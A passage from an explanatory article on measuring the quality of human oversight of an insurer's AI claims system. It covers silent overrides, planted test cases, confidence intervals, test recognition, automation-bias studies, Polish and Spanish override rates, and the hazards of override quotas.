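Suppose the director doesn't know about the 350 silent overrides and wants to know how good the AI is. She asks auditors to check the final outcomes of the 9,800 claims that the log records as accepted. If all 550 overrides were right, handlers corrected 550 of the AI's 800 errors and 250 reached customers, all of them among the accepted claims. The auditors therefore find

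250/9,800 = 2.6%

But the AI was wrong on 600 of those 9,800 claims, the original 800 minus the 200 with recorded overrides. Its own error rate on them was

600/9,800 = 6.1%

The director sees the lower figure and credits it to the AI. She may decide to save money by letting the AI settle claims without handlers. She expects the loss of the 200 recorded overrides to raise errors to 450 per 10,000 claims, but they rise to 800. Over the insurer's 600,000 claims a year, that's 48,000 wrong settlements instead of the 27,000 she expected.

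She might also keep the handlers but give the AI more authority, for example by letting it settle small claims alone. That would be safer if she first had the AI and people independently decide the same random sample of small claims. Comparing their decisions would reveal the AI's own error rate before the change affected any customer.

### Planted test cases

The insurer still has to find out whether 60% is a realistic catch rate for its own staff. The most direct way is to give handlers some recommendations it knows are wrong and see what they do. Airport security has long tested screeners similarly, using software to add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects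 organizations to log overrides with their reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload.

For the insurer, a workable design would be:

1. Copy real claims that closed long enough ago that handlers won't remember them, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Have two experienced people decide each claim separately without seeing any recommendation, and keep only the claims on which they agree.
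3. Attach a wrong recommendation of a kind the AI has actually made, including some wrong payments and some wrong refusals.
4. Attach a *correct* recommendation to other copied claims, to measure how often handlers override good advice.
5. Send the claims to randomly chosen handlers at random times, through the normal queue.
6. Record both what the handler clicks and what she then tries to do in the payment system.

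Step 4 matters because a handler who overrides everything would catch every planted error. A handler who catches the errors but also rejects most of the correct recommendations isn't overseeing the AI. Step 6 matters because a silent override would appear in the AI's log as a missed error. Suppose the insurer plants 250 wrong recommendations, and handlers record an override on 55, silently override 95 and let 100 through. They caught 150 of the 250, or 60%, but counting only the recorded overrides would give a catch rate of 22%.

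A planted error must never take effect. The payment system should recognize the test claims and block any payment, letter or referral after recording the handler's attempt. The block has to work even for payments made by an unusual route, so the insurer should test it on a few claims with a colleague who knows about the exercise. Someone outside the claims department should hold the list of test claims and be able to stop the exercise at any time. The claims also need working phone numbers, answered by someone who knows the file, so that a handler who investigates properly doesn't reach a stranger. Afterward, the insurer has to remove the test claims from its accounts, its performance figures and any data used to retrain the AI.

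Staff should know in advance that the company sometimes plants test cases, but not when. The insurer should report results only for groups and not discipline anyone over them. One or two tests per person would be far too few to judge anyone fairly.

The insurer can avoid planting false advice by having auditors decide live claims before the handler's decision goes out and correct any mistake the handler misses. This tests handlers on the AI's real errors. But if the AI is wrong 8% of the time, auditors would have to read about 3,100 claims to find 250 errors, and their review would delay each claim.

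### How many tests

If 250 handlers each see one planted error and 150 of them catch it, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 54% to 66%. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 points would take about 370 tests. If there were only 20 tests and handlers caught 12 of the errors, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%, so the insurer could not tell whether handlers miss one error in five or three in five.

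Several tests per person add less information, because the same person tends to do well or badly each time. The effective number of tests is

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

where *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number each person sees and *r* is the correlation between one person's results. If 50 handlers see five tests each and *r* is 0.2, the 250 tests are worth only about 139, and the margin grows from 6 points to 8. The insurer has enough handlers to give 250 of them one test each. A small team doesn't, and would have to spread its tests over months and accept a wide interval.

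### When reviewers recognize a test

Handlers may notice that a claimant has no earlier correspondence, or that the repair shop on the invoice closed last year. If a share *k* of handlers recognize a test and all of them then give the right answer, the observed catch rate is

k + (1 − k)c

With *k* at 20% and a true catch rate of 50%, the insurer would observe a rate of 60%. This usually makes the estimate too high, and it may rise as word spreads. A higher catch rate in the third month than in the first could mean that handlers are checking more carefully, or only that they have learned to recognize the tests.

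The insurer can check this by letting handlers flag any claim they suspect is a test. If they flag 4% of both planted and ordinary claims, they can't tell the difference. If they flag 30% of planted claims but only 4% of ordinary ones, the tests need to be more realistic.

Handlers who know that tests exist may also check every claim more carefully. That is good for customers, but the catch rate then measures how handlers perform when they expect tests, and it may fall if the tests stop.

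### Errors that are too easy or too rare

A planted refusal of a claim whose file contains every required document is easy to catch. If the AI's real errors are subtler, perhaps involving a repair estimate that is slightly too high, the tests will make oversight look better than it is. Ghanem proposes a ratio for judging whether a checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. Applied to the insurer, it is

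ratio = share of the AI's own errors that handlers miss/share of planted errors that they miss

Suppose handlers miss 40% of planted errors but 60% of the AI's own errors that auditors find, a ratio of 1.5. The expected number of overrides then falls from 572 to 412 per 10,000 claims, still about double the 200 they recorded.

Some errors can't be planted in a test. Step 2 of the design discards claims on which experts disagree, so the tests can't cover judgment calls, where human oversight may matter most. They also can't cover kinds of error that nobody has thought of. A 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a similar gap, though it tested machines instead of people. Ghanem reports that automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) that the organizers had planted in software. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but no one knows how many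 of those they missed, so the 86% rate may not apply to unplanted flaws.

Rare errors cause a different problem, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it seldom appears. If the AI were wrong on one claim in 1,000 and the insurer planted errors in one claim in 20, handlers would become more alert than normal. Keeping the tests rare avoids this, but collecting enough of them then takes longer. The insurer's AI is wrong 8% of the time, so 250 tests among 600,000 claims would make no noticeable difference.

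### What experiments with wrong advice have found

In several medical experiments, researchers deliberately gave participants wrong advice. The participants knew they were in a study and had no reason to hide what they did, so the results are evidence about people approving advice without checking it, not about covert noncompliance.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That half scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. All the physicians had been trained to use AI,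 so training didn't fully protect them.

An earlier experiment shows how much the catch rate can vary between people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify even without a suggestion, so the wrong advice may not explain the whole drop.

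If the insurer's handlers caught only 20% of errors, the expected number of overrides would be 252 per 10,000 claims, not far above the 200 recorded. The insurer might then conclude that its handlers record nearly all their overrides but miss most errors. Because this conclusion depends on the catch rate, the insurer should measure its own rather than use one from another workplace.

Lack of time can make careful checking impossible. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also looked for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing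 software tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Such shortcuts can be sensible, but they will consistently miss errors they aren't designed to catch. Planted test cases can reveal these gaps if they include errors where reviewers don't usually look.

### Published figures from Poland and Spain

Two European governments have used systems with known override rates. Both systems relied on questionnaires and statistical scoring rather than modern AI, but officials could change the results.

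From 2014, Polish job centers used a computerized interview to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the assigned group, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organization, found that clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Panoptykon's explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

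Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that they kept the system's level in 95% of cases.

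Neither rate shows how well the officials were checking. If Spanish officers wrongly changed 1% of correct levels, an override rate of 5% would fit either a system that was wrong in 7% of cases and officers who caught 60% of its errors, or a system that was wrong in 21% of cases and officers who caught 20%. The rate also can't show how often officers thought the level was too high, because they could not lower it.

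The figures also leave out input manipulation. A Polish clerk who wanted someone assigned to a different group could have steered the answers during the interview, and a Spanish officer could have done the same with the questionnaire. Neither case would have been recorded as an override.

For either system, an independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen cases would have been more informative than the override rate. Reviewers could have decided each case without seeing the computer's result, then checked how often officials had corrected the computer's mistakes.

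### Does measuring overrides set a quota?

Once the insurer calculates an expected override rate of 5.7%, managers might require handlers to meet it. Handlers could then make up overrides, just as staff at the Chinese medical-device company made up queries to meet a quota.

This would do harm. Suppose handlers have recorded 200 overrides, all of them right, and made no silent ones. To match the expected rate, they override another 372 claims at random, for a total of 572. Only 6.1% of the remaining recommendations are wrong, so the extra overrides would fix about 23 errors and create about 349, even if handlers always chose the right outcome when the AI was wrong. Wrong settlements would rise from 600 to about 926.

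A fixed target would also become wrong whenever the AI improved. If its error rate fell from 8% to 2%, equally careful handlers would make 218 overrides per 10,000 claims instead of 572. A manager who still expected 572 would be punishing handlers because the AI made fewer errors.

The insurer can reduce this risk by using the expected rate only to decide whether to investigate, and never setting an override target for a team or an individual. If the director needs a regular measure of oversight, she should use both the share of wrong recommendations in the planted tests that handlers caught and the share of correct ones they left alone. Extra overrides made at random would slightly raise the first share but lower the second. Handlers could still score well by learning to recognize the tests, so the insurer would have to keep changing them.

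The critic is right that some managers will turn any published number into a target. But a manager who sees only the 200 recorded overrides can already misuse that number by taking it as proof that the AI rarely makes mistakes.
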